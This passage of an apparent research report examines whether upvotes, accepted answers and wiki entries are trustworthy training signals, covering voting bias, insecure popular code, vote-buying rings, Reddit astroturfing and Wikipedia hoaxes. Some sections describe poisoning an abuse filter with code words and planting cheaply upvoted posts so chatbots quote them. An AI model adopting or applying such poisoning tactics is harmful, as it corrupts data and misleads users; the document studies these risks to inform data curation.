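Question-and-answer sites create a similar advantage for the answer listed first. Before August 2009, Stack Exchange put the older answer first when two had the same score. It then began to order ties at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) used this change to separate the effect of position from that of score. On Stack Overflow, voters were up to 30% more likely to choose the older answer when it always came first than when the order was random. This advantage increased with the number of answers on the page.

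The same researchers asked paid workers to pick the best answers to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Some workers saw the answers with made-up scores, sorted from highest to lowest. When there were two answers, these workers chose the top one 58% of the time. When there were eight, they chose one from the top half 68% of the time. After accounting for position, the researchers detected no separate effect from the displayed score.

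When a question had two answers, real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites followed almost the same pattern as the workers' choices, although the better answer should have been on top more often on those sites. Burghardt and colleagues concluded that position usually matters more than quality. That goes slightly further than the evidence, since similar patterns can have different causes. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, so quality may have had some influence.

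Voters also respond to who wrote an answer. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) estimated the separate effects of reputation, position and early votes on Stack Exchange. They used instrumental variables, each of which affects votes only through the factor being studied, such as an answer's position. By their estimates, ordinary regression understated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and that of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. These figures depend on the instruments being suitable, which data alone can't prove.

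When Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues made preference pairs from Stack Exchange, their labelling rules didn't correct for an answer's position or its author's reputation. A preference model trained on such pairs may therefore learn to favour the kind of answer that gets posted first or that well-known users write. If the first answer is often the shortest, for example, the model could learn to score answers higher for being short.

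### How well scores match people's preferences

One way to check a score is to ask people who can't see it. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) built an online game in which players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles but not their scores, and chose the one they preferred. The game collected 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because test players had complained that pairs of ordinary images were too hard. The scores would probably have matched players' preferences less often on randomly chosen pairs.

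This suggests that a narrow lead in votes is weak evidence that people prefer an answer. Yet Wang and colleagues trained preference models about as well on pairs of answers with close votes as on pairs with lopsided votes. One possible reason is that honest errors cancel out. Another is that people vote more carefully on programming answers than on pictures.

Stoddard's study of Reddit and Hacker News gives a more favourable view of votes. Stoddard used repeated observations of each article at different positions and ages to estimate how many votes it would have received if equal numbers of people had seen each article without seeing its score. The method also worked well on the MusicLab data, where the control world provided a measure of quality to check it against. Popularity on the two sites matched estimated quality more closely than Stoddard had expected, and the most popular articles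 were probably among the best available.

However, quality here means how much the site's users would have liked an article, and the Reddit data covered only the top 500 posts in each subreddit's ranking. It left out posts that sank immediately, which could be just as good. According to Dev and colleagues, Gilbert found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Stoddard answers that people resubmit good links, which gives at least one copy a better chance of succeeding.

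Votes are therefore most useful for choosing between extremes. This may be part of the reason why DCLM's classifier improved benchmark results.

### Popular answers with insecure code

A programmer may use an answer for years without discovering a security flaw in it. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied Stack Overflow answers about Java security. They selected code that appeared in at least two similar copies and labelled it secure or insecure by reading it against fixed criteria. Of the resulting 1,429 answers, 45% were insecure.

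| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted by the person who asked | 38% | 37% |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |

Votes don't appear to have helped readers tell secure code from insecure code. Insecure answers had a higher average score, but Fischer and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the order of the scores rather than their averages (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average.

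Acceptance didn't help identify secure answers either, although Askell and colleagues gave accepted answers an extra grade when making their preference pairs. Reputation didn't help much, since 71 of 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure.

The worst category was SSL/TLS, which encrypts web traffic and checks a server's identity. Of the 505 answers about it, 355 were insecure. Programmers often ask about SSL/TLS because a connection has failed, and the simplest fix is to turn off the check that caused the error. Voters can see that the fix works without noticing that it removes the protection.

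These results don't apply equally to every programming question. If code fails to run, readers will probably notice and downvote it. Insecure code is harder to notice because it can do exactly what the person asked for.

Other users sometimes warn that a snippet is insecure. But *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), which examined insecure snippets that had ended up in Android apps, found it highly doubtful that warnings affected the answers' scores.

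An answer keeps its old votes after its advice goes out of date, which can make the problem worse. Some of the insecure answers in the Java study recommended methods that researchers broke only later. But in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they identified were probably already obsolete when users posted them. Users had updated only 20.5% of answers after someone noticed that they were obsolete.

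### Do models repeat the mistakes?

Some older chatbots repeated at least one widespread mistake, a flawed way of writing a small web server that could let outsiders read files the server was supposed to keep private. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced the flaw to a code snippet from 2010. By late 2015, the code had reached Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views. A few developers suspected a problem, but others tested the code and believed it was safe, probably because ordinary browsers hid the flaw.

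The researchers asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Microsoft's Copilot, to write such a server. The code had the flaw in 76 of 80 trials. When they asked the chatbots to make the code secure, 42 of the 80 revised versions still had it. When they asked for secure code from the start, the flaw appeared in 56 of 80 trials.

The experiment can't show that Stack Overflow, let alone its votes, was responsible. The researchers found the same flaw in 1,756 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and in programming courses, and the chatbots' developers may have trained on any of these.

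Newer models seem to avoid many of the old insecure patterns. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) compared 117 code samples from Stack Overflow answers that had positive vote scores with 411 samples from nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The samples covered 31 tasks, mostly involving security, such as storing passwords. Automatic checks looked for known good and bad patterns, and each sample's security score was the share of good patterns it contained minus the share of bad ones. The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers 0.12.

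The models were less safe in some ways. In tasks where the check applied, they wrote a secret directly into the code 36% of the time, while none of the Stack Overflow answers did. The secret is usually a placeholder in a complete program, but it becomes a weakness if a programmer uses the program without replacing the placeholder. The models also used a risky way of running system commands in 42% of relevant samples, compared with 14% for the human answers.

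The overall gap of 0.28 is less certain than it looks. The models' code averaged 50 lines and the human code 14, so the models had more room to include both good and bad patterns. Many Stack Overflow answers were only fragments that addressed a narrower question. Some tasks had no human samples, and password storage had only six, of which one (17%) used a strong method.

Rashidi suggests that the models have absorbed more recent advice than the old, highly upvoted answers contain. If so, the votes on those answers didn't keep the models from learning the newer advice. But nobody appears to have trained the same model with and without Stack Overflow's votes to see whether the votes themselves make insecure code more likely.

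The site may also hold some of the corrections. *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026) describes a system that takes a model's code, finds Stack Overflow discussions of similar code that mention security concerns, and gives them to the model to guide a revision. The system uses comments as well as answers, and a comment can explain a flaw in an answer that has hundreds of upvotes. A developer who keeps only the answers and their scores would lose that explanation.

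## How are votes manipulated, and how often?

People manipulate votes by organising other voters, running many accounts or paying someone else to do it. Nobody outside the sites knows how often this happens. Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, but no large site appears to have published an estimate of what share of its votes are false. Even such an estimate would be of little use for judging individual entries, because most have so few votes that a handful of accounts can decide their order.

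### Why a few accounts are enough

Votes are heavy-tailed, meaning a few entries get a large share of the votes and most get very few. In Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment, for example, most comments received no votes.

Suppose a group wants to move the second definition of a word above the first. Each account can upvote the second and downvote the first, which narrows the gap in net votes by 2, so the group needs slightly more accounts than half the gap.

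| Lead of the top definition | Accounts needed to reverse it |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 501 |

If the accounts can only upvote, the group needs about twice as many. The table's figures also hold only if nobody else votes in the meantime, which is more likely for an obscure word than for a famous one.

An experiment on Reddit showed the same contrast. According to Vice, researchers with 50 fake accounts easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a subreddit about computer security. They had less success on r/worldnews, where many more people voted, but could still push a post's score down from 70 to 30.

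A small share of false votes can affect a large share of entries. Ten accounts that each vote on 1,000 obscure definitions cast 10,000 votes in total, but they could decide which definition comes first for most of those words. The same number of votes on one popular post might change nothing.

Requiring a minimum score avoids some of the problem. DCLM, for example, required the best comment in an ELI5 thread to have a score of at least 5. But five extra upvotes would lift a comment from 0 to 5.

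### Brigades and friends

A brigade doesn't need fake accounts, because its members are real people who have agreed to act together. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) studied /pol/, a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Its users had tried to skew online polls after presidential debates and had organised "raids" on other sites. A call for a raid was often just a link with the words "you know what to do".

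The researchers looked for raids in the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that /pol/ users had linked to. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ thread was active. The more closely the timing of the comments matched the thread, the more of them contained hateful words. Videos with closely matched timing also tended to share commenters with other videos, which suggests that some accounts took part repeatedly.

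The researchers didn't claim they could identify individual raids, and they counted comments rather than votes. Still, voting takes less effort than commenting, so a group that can organise comments can probably organise votes too.

A brigade can be hard to distinguish from a large group of enthusiasts. In 2016, users of r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, upvoted its threads so actively that they became prominent across Reddit, Fortune (2016) reported. They were voting in their own subreddit, so this wasn't brigading in the usual sense, and many of them presumably liked what they upvoted. OpenAI's filter for WebText didn't distinguish between the two because it used only a post's score.

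A much smaller group can boost a post by upvoting it before most people have seen it. Glenski and Weninger's results suggest that this can work even if the site later removes the votes, because the upvoted posts ended with higher scores even without the program's own votes. An upvote on a post still had an effect when it came an hour late, but the effect on comments faded as the delay grew and was no longer statistically significant after an hour.

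Friends who coordinate their votes may not think of it as cheating. In a 2016 case on Stack Overflow, a moderator deleted a user's account because the user and several friends had been "propping up low-quality or incorrect content" with coordinated votes. The friends who had contributed more to the site were warned but kept their accounts, and staff cancelled their votes.

### Six kinds of cheating on Stack Overflow

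That case appears in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed catalogue of manipulation on a question-and-answer site. The researchers studied posts from two "meta" sites, where users discuss how Stack Overflow and the wider Stack Exchange network should run. In March 2018 they searched both sites for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts, and read a random sample of 1,697.

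Only 74 of the sampled posts described a way of cheating, while 204 discussed solutions. The researchers sorted the cheating into six types.

| Type | What users reported |
|---|---|
| Voting ring | Members of a group repeatedly upvote one another's posts |
| Bounty gaming | An asker gives a friend the bounty (reputation points offered for a good answer), or friends upvote a question because it carries one |
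| Revenge voting | Someone downvotes a user's posts to get back at them |
| Badge hunting | A group downvotes its own question and upvotes an answer to it, to earn a badge for answering bad questions well |
| Edit gaming | A user makes trivial edits to other people's posts, earning 2 points for each one accepted |
| Closing ring | A group flags a user's posts so that the site will close them |

Voting rings came up most often, followed by bounty gaming. When the researchers searched again in September 2020, they found no new types.

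One report described a ring of students, apparently from a single university, who had created dozens of accounts. They used some to post terrible questions and others to answer them, mostly with plagiarised text. The accounts then upvoted one another heavily. Another report explained that new accounts could earn enough reputation to vote by accepting one another's answers.

This kind of ring could affect preference pairs, because it produces both upvotes and acceptances. Under the rule Askell and colleagues used, an accepted answer with four upvotes gets a grade of 3, while an honest answer with three upvotes that the asker hasn't accepted gets a grade of 2. A ring of five accounts could therefore make a copied answer the "better" one in a pair. But if nobody outside the ring answers its question, there is no honest answer to compare the copied one with.

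Revenge voting can also lower the grade of a good answer. One user reported four bouts of it. Two were massive and easy to notice. In the other two, the attacker downvoted only three or four of the user's top-rated questions.

Stack Overflow cancels some of these votes when it discovers them, but copies that developers saved earlier keep the old scores.

### Why user reports can't give a rate

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues concluded that voting rings were the most common type of fraud on Stack Overflow, but their method can't establish that. They collected posts by searching for "voting ring", so the results were bound to include many posts about rings. They chose the phrase because users often applied it to other kinds of fraud too, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

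The 74 posts that described cheating made up about 4% of the posts in a set of search results. That figure doesn't measure the share of votes or users involved, because a single post can describe dozens of accounts and several posts can discuss the same ring.

Users also report only what they notice. Stack Overflow doesn't publish who cast each vote, so other users may see little sign of a careful voting ring. When one user was surprised that the site had gone nearly six years without such a problem, another suggested that it might have taken six years to catch one. Some reports could also be false alarms, since a user whose bad answer gets several honest downvotes may suspect revenge.

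The researchers also wrote two programs to find suspicious accounts without relying on complaints. The difficulty with this approach is telling voting rings from ordinary groups of colleagues.

### Bought votes and automated accounts

People who can't get enough votes from friends can buy them. The Daily Dot described an older investigation in which two reporters found Reddit accounts on sale for $10 to $150 each, depending on age and karma. Buying enough accounts to push a story to the top of a subreddit would have been expensive. A teenager in New Zealand offered a cheaper program that used thousands of bought accounts to deliver upvotes or downvotes on request.

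The publicity firm Hack PR bought Reddit upvotes through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to promote a campaign. It spent $255, according to The Next Web (2017). More than 50 media outlets covered the campaign in the first few days, and its website eventually received 6 million hits. The firm also posted each new article to Reddit and bought upvotes for it, so votes and press coverage could increase each other. But these figures come from the firm, which has an interest in making its methods look effective, and some of the coverage might have come without the votes.

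Prices have apparently fallen since then. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller's price of $0.02 an upvote and estimates that 20 votes, costing about 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. This is weak evidence of what manipulation costs, because the price comes from an advertisement and some of the votes may never arrive or may disappear when Reddit detects them.

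Sites may not detect manipulated votes, though. Glenski and Weninger ran a program that cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit over five months. They checked regularly and found no sign that the site had blocked the program or ignored its votes. The program picked posts and comments without favouring any author or subject, so it would have been harder to spot than one promoting a single product. The votes date from 2013 and 2014, and Reddit has changed its defences since.

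Bots caused much more trouble for Digg, a site where users vote on links, which relaunched in 2026 and closed after two months. According to TechSpot, the team had banned thousands of fake or AI-run accounts and used commercial tools against them, but still couldn't ensure that votes and comments came from real people. The Daily Dot reported that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, called the number of bots "unprecedented". He also said the company had struggled to find a product people wanted, so bots may not have been the only reason it closed.

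Some marketers pay for the text as well as the votes. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had spammed r/biohackers, a subreddit about improving one's own body. Shanzila Ahmed, whose firm helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, said in The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) that ChatGPT had cited some of the firm's Reddit posts within a day, although Reddit later removed some of them. Some of the firm's customers had also created their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. Such campaigns mostly aim at live AI answers, but the posts can also end up in training data if they stay online long enough to be copied.

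### Urban Dictionary takes voting offline

Urban Dictionary had let users vote on definitions since 1999. On 23 November 2025, the site said it had temporarily removed the feature earlier that year because voting had become "increasingly vulnerable to manipulation" (Urban Dictionary, 2025). Users complained, and voting returned in November with checks meant to ensure that a person, not a program, casts each vote. Aaron Peckham, the founder, acknowledged that the new process was a little slower.

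The checks should make automated voting harder, but they may do much less against a brigade, whose members are real people and can pass them. If the slower process also discourages casual voters, new definitions will collect fewer votes, and a small, determined group will have more influence over their order.

In the post, Peckham didn't estimate how many votes had been false, identify the definitions they had affected, or mention whether the company had corrected the old counts. A definition that bots helped push to the top could still be there, with honest votes added by people who saw it before the other definitions.

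Urban Dictionary now offers those vote counts for sale to AI developers. On its licensing page, the company promises that "Every entry is written and ranked by people who use the words." That claim is hard to reconcile with the reason for suspending voting, unless the company has since removed the false votes.

Vote counts from before the suspension may include automated votes. Correcting for them would require information that the company hasn't published, such as which votes it considers suspicious. Definitions added during the suspension couldn't collect votes until the feature returned, so their counts may be low for reasons unrelated to quality. A developer who buys the data could deal with this by comparing only definitions of about the same age.

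### Campaigns to change what a word means

A group can also try to change how people use a word without voting on its definitions. The best-measured attempt is Operation Google, which began on /pol/ on 22 September 2016. Google had just announced machine-learning software to detect abuse. In response, a /pol/ user proposed replacing racial and antisemitic slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" and "Skype".

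A filter that detected only the old slurs would miss abuse containing the new code words. If its developers then trained it on examples of that abuse, it might start to flag harmless sentences about Google, which would be a form of data poisoning.

*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* found that on the campaign's first day, "google" rose to more than five times its normal rate on /pol/, while "Skype" nearly doubled. Four days later the burst was over, although both words remained somewhat more common than before. Use of the ordinary slurs didn't noticeably change, so users seem to have adopted the code words in addition to them.

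Hardly any of this reached Twitter. The researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets, which would mean roughly 500 across Twitter. They noted that the campaign had received more press coverage than they would expect from these numbers. But they counted only hashtags, and some people used the code without them. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017), Magu, Joshi and Luo found enough users of code words such as "Googles" and "Bings" to study them as a group.

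These counts don't show whether the campaign affected Google's filter. To change how a filter or language model interprets a word as common as "Google", a group would have to compete with an enormous number of ordinary uses. A rare or new word would be an easier target.

A dictionary is even easier to manipulate, since a single entry can supply a meaning that few people use. In 2013, five votes from volunteers could be enough to admit a definition to Urban Dictionary, according to Vice's *How Urban Dictionary Became a Cesspool for Racists and Misogynists*. The volunteers were visitors who chose to review submissions, and they rejected about two-thirds of them. A few friends could therefore have helped an entry through, but other reviewers could still have voted against it. No one appears to have measured an organised attempt to redefine a word on the site by voting.

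### How much manipulation does Reddit find?

Reddit publishes more figures than most sites. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a June 2026 post that it revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land. The company also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users see them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

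Reddit did not say how many votes its users cast, so we don't know what share of them the 2 million revoked votes made up. The share would be 1% if users cast 200 million votes a day and 0.1% if they cast 2 billion. The 2 million figure also leaves out false votes that Reddit missed, and it may include honest votes that looked suspicious.

It is also unclear how quickly Reddit revokes a false vote. A vote revoked within seconds probably has no effect, but if Reddit takes a day, other users may already have seen the post and voted on it.

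Changes in the numbers are hard to interpret too. Reddit said that improved automated systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. The Star reported that the company attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than to a meaningful increase in spam. That may well be right, but a count of detected spam can't confirm it. Reddit also said that users saw 20% less spam. According to The Star, this was relative to the same quarter a year earlier, but according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, it was relative to the previous three months.

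Reddit's half-yearly transparency reports include a clearer total, but they mainly count text rather than votes. One report covered about 5.3 billion posts, comments and messages. Reddit's staff and systems removed 1.5% of these, and 1.8% of those removals were for manipulation other than spam. That is about 1.4 million items, or roughly one in 3,700 of the total. Spam accounted for two-thirds of the removals, and some of it was probably also meant to manipulate readers, so the 1.4 million figure is likely an undercount. In the second half of 2025, spam still made up the largest share of these removals, at 54%.

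Volunteer moderators were responsible for more than 52% of the posts and comments removed in that half-year, according to The Star. But a Reddit feature that lets users hide their posting history has made moderators' work harder. One moderator told others in 2025 that bot farms usually bought accounts in bulk, and suggested that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history, PPC Land reported. Older accounts cost more, so this rule would make it more expensive for bot farms to hide their accounts' histories.

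Outsiders have tried to estimate manipulation without Reddit's private data. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh looked for astroturfing, which is paid promotion disguised as the opinions of ordinary people, in 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where users asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the figure was 31%, compared with an expected 8%.

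Those accounts could belong to paid promoters or to people who really like one brand of knife. Vijeh checked their full histories and found that the accounts were about four and a half years old and had posted in 66 subreddits, much like a comparison group. They are therefore unlikely to be a batch of newly created bots. They could still be bought accounts, which can come with a long history, or belong to real hobbyists whom a company has paid.

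## How do invented entries get into dictionaries and wikis, and how long do they last?

Invented entries get in because most of these sites publish text with little or no checking and rely on readers to find mistakes later. Of the hoax articles that volunteers on the English Wikipedia eventually discover, they flag about 90% within an hour of first reviewing them, but about 1% last for more than a year. Urban Dictionary does not require words to be in use, and some small wikis have too few fluent readers to notice mistakes.

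A model can learn from an entry only if the entry is online when somebody copies the site. Entries that stay up longer are more likely to end up in a corpus, but a bad edit that lasts ten minutes can get in if the site is copied during that time.

### Words that nobody uses

In 2013, five volunteers' votes could be enough to get a definition into Urban Dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues quote the site's founder, Aaron Peckham, as saying that incorrect and opinionated entries make definitions "more entertaining and sometimes more accurate and honest".

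The invented word "Emptybottleaphobia" is one result of this policy. The researchers also found an entry for one man's nickname for his boyfriend and another about a man who cooks very good beef stew. Both entries may well be true, but neither defines a word that other people use.

The low bar also lets Urban Dictionary record slang while it is new, when a dictionary that waits for solid evidence will miss it. Urban Dictionary's first definition of "selfie" dates from 2009, four years before OxfordDictionaries.com added the word. It had 11 entries for "loml" ("love of my life"), which Wiktionary didn't cover at the time.

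One simple precaution is to ignore any word with only one entry. The researchers' comparison with Wiktionary gives an idea of what this would lose.

| Urban Dictionary headwords | All | With at least two entries | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Also in Wiktionary | 93,167 | 50,522 | 46% |
| Not in Wiktionary | 1,698,812 | 220,661 | 87% |

The rule removes most of the words Wiktionary lacks, but also nearly half of those it includes. It would be easy to defeat, since a friend could add a second definition. Having many definitions doesn't prove that a phrase is in ordinary use either. "Canada's history" had 583 definitions, more than "school", and it is hard to believe that so many people needed to explain the phrase.

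Invented slang could affect software before today's language models existed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier researchers used Urban Dictionary to automatically explain unfamiliar words and to help programs interpret tweets. Courts have also consulted Urban Dictionary.

### How quickly Wikipedia finds a hoax

Wikipedia checks new articles much more carefully. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. These were whole articles about people, places or events that didn't exist or that the writer had seriously misrepresented.

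Since November 2007, each new Wikipedia article has appeared on a special page where trusted volunteers approve it or flag it as suspicious, a process editors call patrolling. They patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted from this first review until somebody flagged it.

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
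|---|---:|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Most hoaxes fail at once, but those that pass the first review can last a long time. A hoax that had survived one day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. About 1% of hoaxes, or roughly 200 fake articles, stood for over a year.

The successful hoaxes were nearly twice as long as genuine articles on average, but had fewer of the links and summary boxes that Wikipedia articles usually contain. Their creators had often registered just before writing them. Anonymous users had mentioned some of the imaginary subjects in other articles shortly before the hoaxes appeared. The researchers suspect that these users were sometimes the hoaxers.

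Hoaxes are hard to spot just by reading them. In one study, people compared a hoax with a genuine article without searching the web. They picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles that looked well formatted.

Few hoaxes had many readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week and had usable traffic records, the median was 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles of the same age. But 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each before editors caught them. Low readership probably limits the effect of most hoaxes on people, but it limits the effect on models much less, because a program that copies the whole encyclopedia takes the unread articles along with the popular ones.

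The flagging rates also make Wikipedia look a little better than it is, because they leave out hoaxes that nobody has found. Kumar and colleagues later found some of these by running a detection program over old articles. The rates also leave out false sentences in genuine articles, such as the claim that people had suspected the journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Such cases are hard to count because editors have no standard way of tagging a single false fact.

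Invented entries can survive even close inspection. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status to an account of the imaginary "Bicholim conflict", and it kept that status for about five years until they discovered the hoax in 2012.

### A decade of invented Russian history

One of Wikipedia's largest hoaxes, on the Chinese edition, lasted even longer. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how a fantasy novelist called Yifan discovered it while looking for ideas. He was reading about a medieval silver mine at Kashin, supposedly worked by some 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen. According to the articles, the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow fought a series of wars over the mine between 1305 and 1485.

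Yifan became suspicious when he tried to learn more. The Russian versions of the articles were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, which was odd for articles about Russian history. A footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. The mine had never existed, although Kashin is a real town and the two states were rivals.

The writer, known as Zhemao, had created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, adding several million words. She began in 2010 with stories about a corrupt Qing dynasty official and moved on to Russia in 2012. She claimed on her profile to have a degree in Russian history, but later admitted that she was a housewife with a high-school education.

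She also used at least four Wikipedia accounts, which made one another look credible by giving the impression that several people knew the subject and agreed about it. If Wikipedia had ranked entries by votes, she might also have used the accounts to upvote her own work.

Zhemao said in her apology that she had written most of the fake entries to fill gaps left by the first few. This probably made the hoax harder to detect, because a reader who doubted the article on the mine could look it up and find supporting articles on the war and the generals. Kumar and colleagues found that genuine subjects usually have more mentions in other articles than hoaxes do, but someone who writes 206 articles can add those mentions herself.

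Volunteers had promoted one of the articles she worked on, about Soviet deportations of Chinese people, to "featured" status, and others had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. The Russian translation removes the clue that Yifan noticed, because a reader who checks the Russian edition will find a matching article.

Editors had deleted most of the fictitious articles by 17 June 2022. They kept a few that other people had improved and undid her changes to existing pages. In a notice, they warned that some affected entries might remain and that the false information might have reached other sites. In its own report, Sixth Tone at first wrongly assumed that the town was imaginary too, but corrected this after a Russian-language news site identified the place.

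A developer who used a Chinese Wikipedia snapshot from the later part of that decade would probably have collected a lot of this material.

### When a hoax acquires a source

A false entry becomes harder to remove once somebody outside the wiki repeats it. Circular sourcing happens when a publication copies a claim from a wiki and an editor then cites that publication as evidence for the claim.

Suppose someone adds a false founding date to a Wikipedia article about a small town. A journalist uses the date without checking it or mentioning Wikipedia. A year later, an editor trying to improve the article finds the news story and cites it for the date. The false date now has a respectable source, so if another editor deletes it, a third can restore it and point to the newspaper.

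Kumar and colleagues report that a Wikipedia article presented "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented god, as an Aboriginal Australian deity until March 2015. By then, at least one nonfiction book had listed him as a real god, and a science fiction writer had named a character after him. If an editor had cited the nonfiction book in the article, that would have completed the circle of citations.

A language model can be misled even if nobody adds the footnote. When a corpus contains the wiki article, the book and a few web pages based on either, the model trains on the same claim several times. Developers remove duplicate text, which should deal with pages that repeat one definition, as those for "Emptybottleaphobia" did. It may not catch passages that reword the claim.

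This also makes it risky to judge a claim by how many sources repeat it. Five pages that agree may all go back to one hoax, in which case the repetition adds no evidence. A program that has only the text usually can't distinguish this from good evidence, such as five pages whose writers each checked a different archive.

### Wikis with few fluent readers

Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions, with about 65 million articles in total, according to *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024). The English edition has enough volunteers to review most new pages within an hour. Some other editions have only one or two regular contributors who speak the language, so an invented entry may go unchallenged.

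The best-known example is the Wikipedia in Scots, a Germanic language of Lowland Scotland. A teenager in the United States who couldn't speak Scots began posting articles there around 2008, according to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020). Scots speakers had complained for years, but the complaints came to a head only in August 2020, after a user called Ultach wrote about the problem on Reddit.

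Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Spectator Australia's *Scots* (2020) put the teenager's share at between a fifth and a half of 60,000 entries, or 12,000 to 30,000. His start date is also uncertain. The magazine reported that he had been writing since the age of 12, and a Guardian report that Wikipedia cites gave his age as 19 in 2020. He would then have started in about 2013 rather than 2008, though the articles stayed up for years in either case.

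Unlike the error about the silver mine, this one was in the language. One article began, "The Roman Catholic Kirk is the lairgest Christian denomination in aw the warld". The statement is true, so a fact-checker would have approved it, but it reads like an English sentence with some words respelled. Only someone who knew Scots could have caught the error.

That may be the worse error for a language model, because the corpus contains many other texts with facts about the Catholic Church but far less writing in Scots that could correct a false impression of how people use the language. He apparently meant no harm, and a deliberate hoaxer would have had trouble producing as much text.

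Machine translation now lets people add invented text to wikis much faster. The Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides whether language editions open or close, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two of them had contributed to the wiki in two decades, according to a committee member's comment in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with text, much of it nonsense, from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate.

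Little other Greenlandic text exists to make up for this. Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that Danish and English dominate the higher education open to Greenlanders in Denmark, and that public authorities often write legal documents in Danish. A developer who wants Greenlandic text may therefore turn to Wikipedia, even if the articles are bad.

The result can be a loop in which a weak translation program produces faulty articles, a developer trains the next program on them, and someone uses that program to write more. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* reports that poor data in such languages typically leads to poor and untrustworthy models. It is harder to say how much worse the loop makes the translations, since a program with very little good Greenlandic to learn from would probably translate badly anyway.

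The size of a Wikipedia edition isn't a reliable guide to its quality, because one person with a translation program can create thousands of pages. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* found systematic differences in quality between editions regardless of their size. The paper's cleaning steps each removed a different kind of bad text, so a developer would need several of them.

Copies of a wiki can keep going out after it closes. In November 2025, staff opened a task on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the foundation's public work tracker, to stop Wikimedia Enterprise from producing snapshots of closed editions. They later moved the task to a column for blocked or paused work.

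Large Wikipedia editions have also had trouble with machine translation. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported on the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate articles using chatbots. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. Some paragraphs in an article on the 1879 French Senate election cited unrelated sources. A draft about a noble family cited a page of a book that didn't mention the family.

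Such citations can get past a quick review because the book is real and the page number looks precise. Someone has to open the book to discover the problem, and the translators had little time for that. A job listing offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, which is two to eight hours per article at full time. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's president, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that some of the worst cases came from translators who worked unusually fast.

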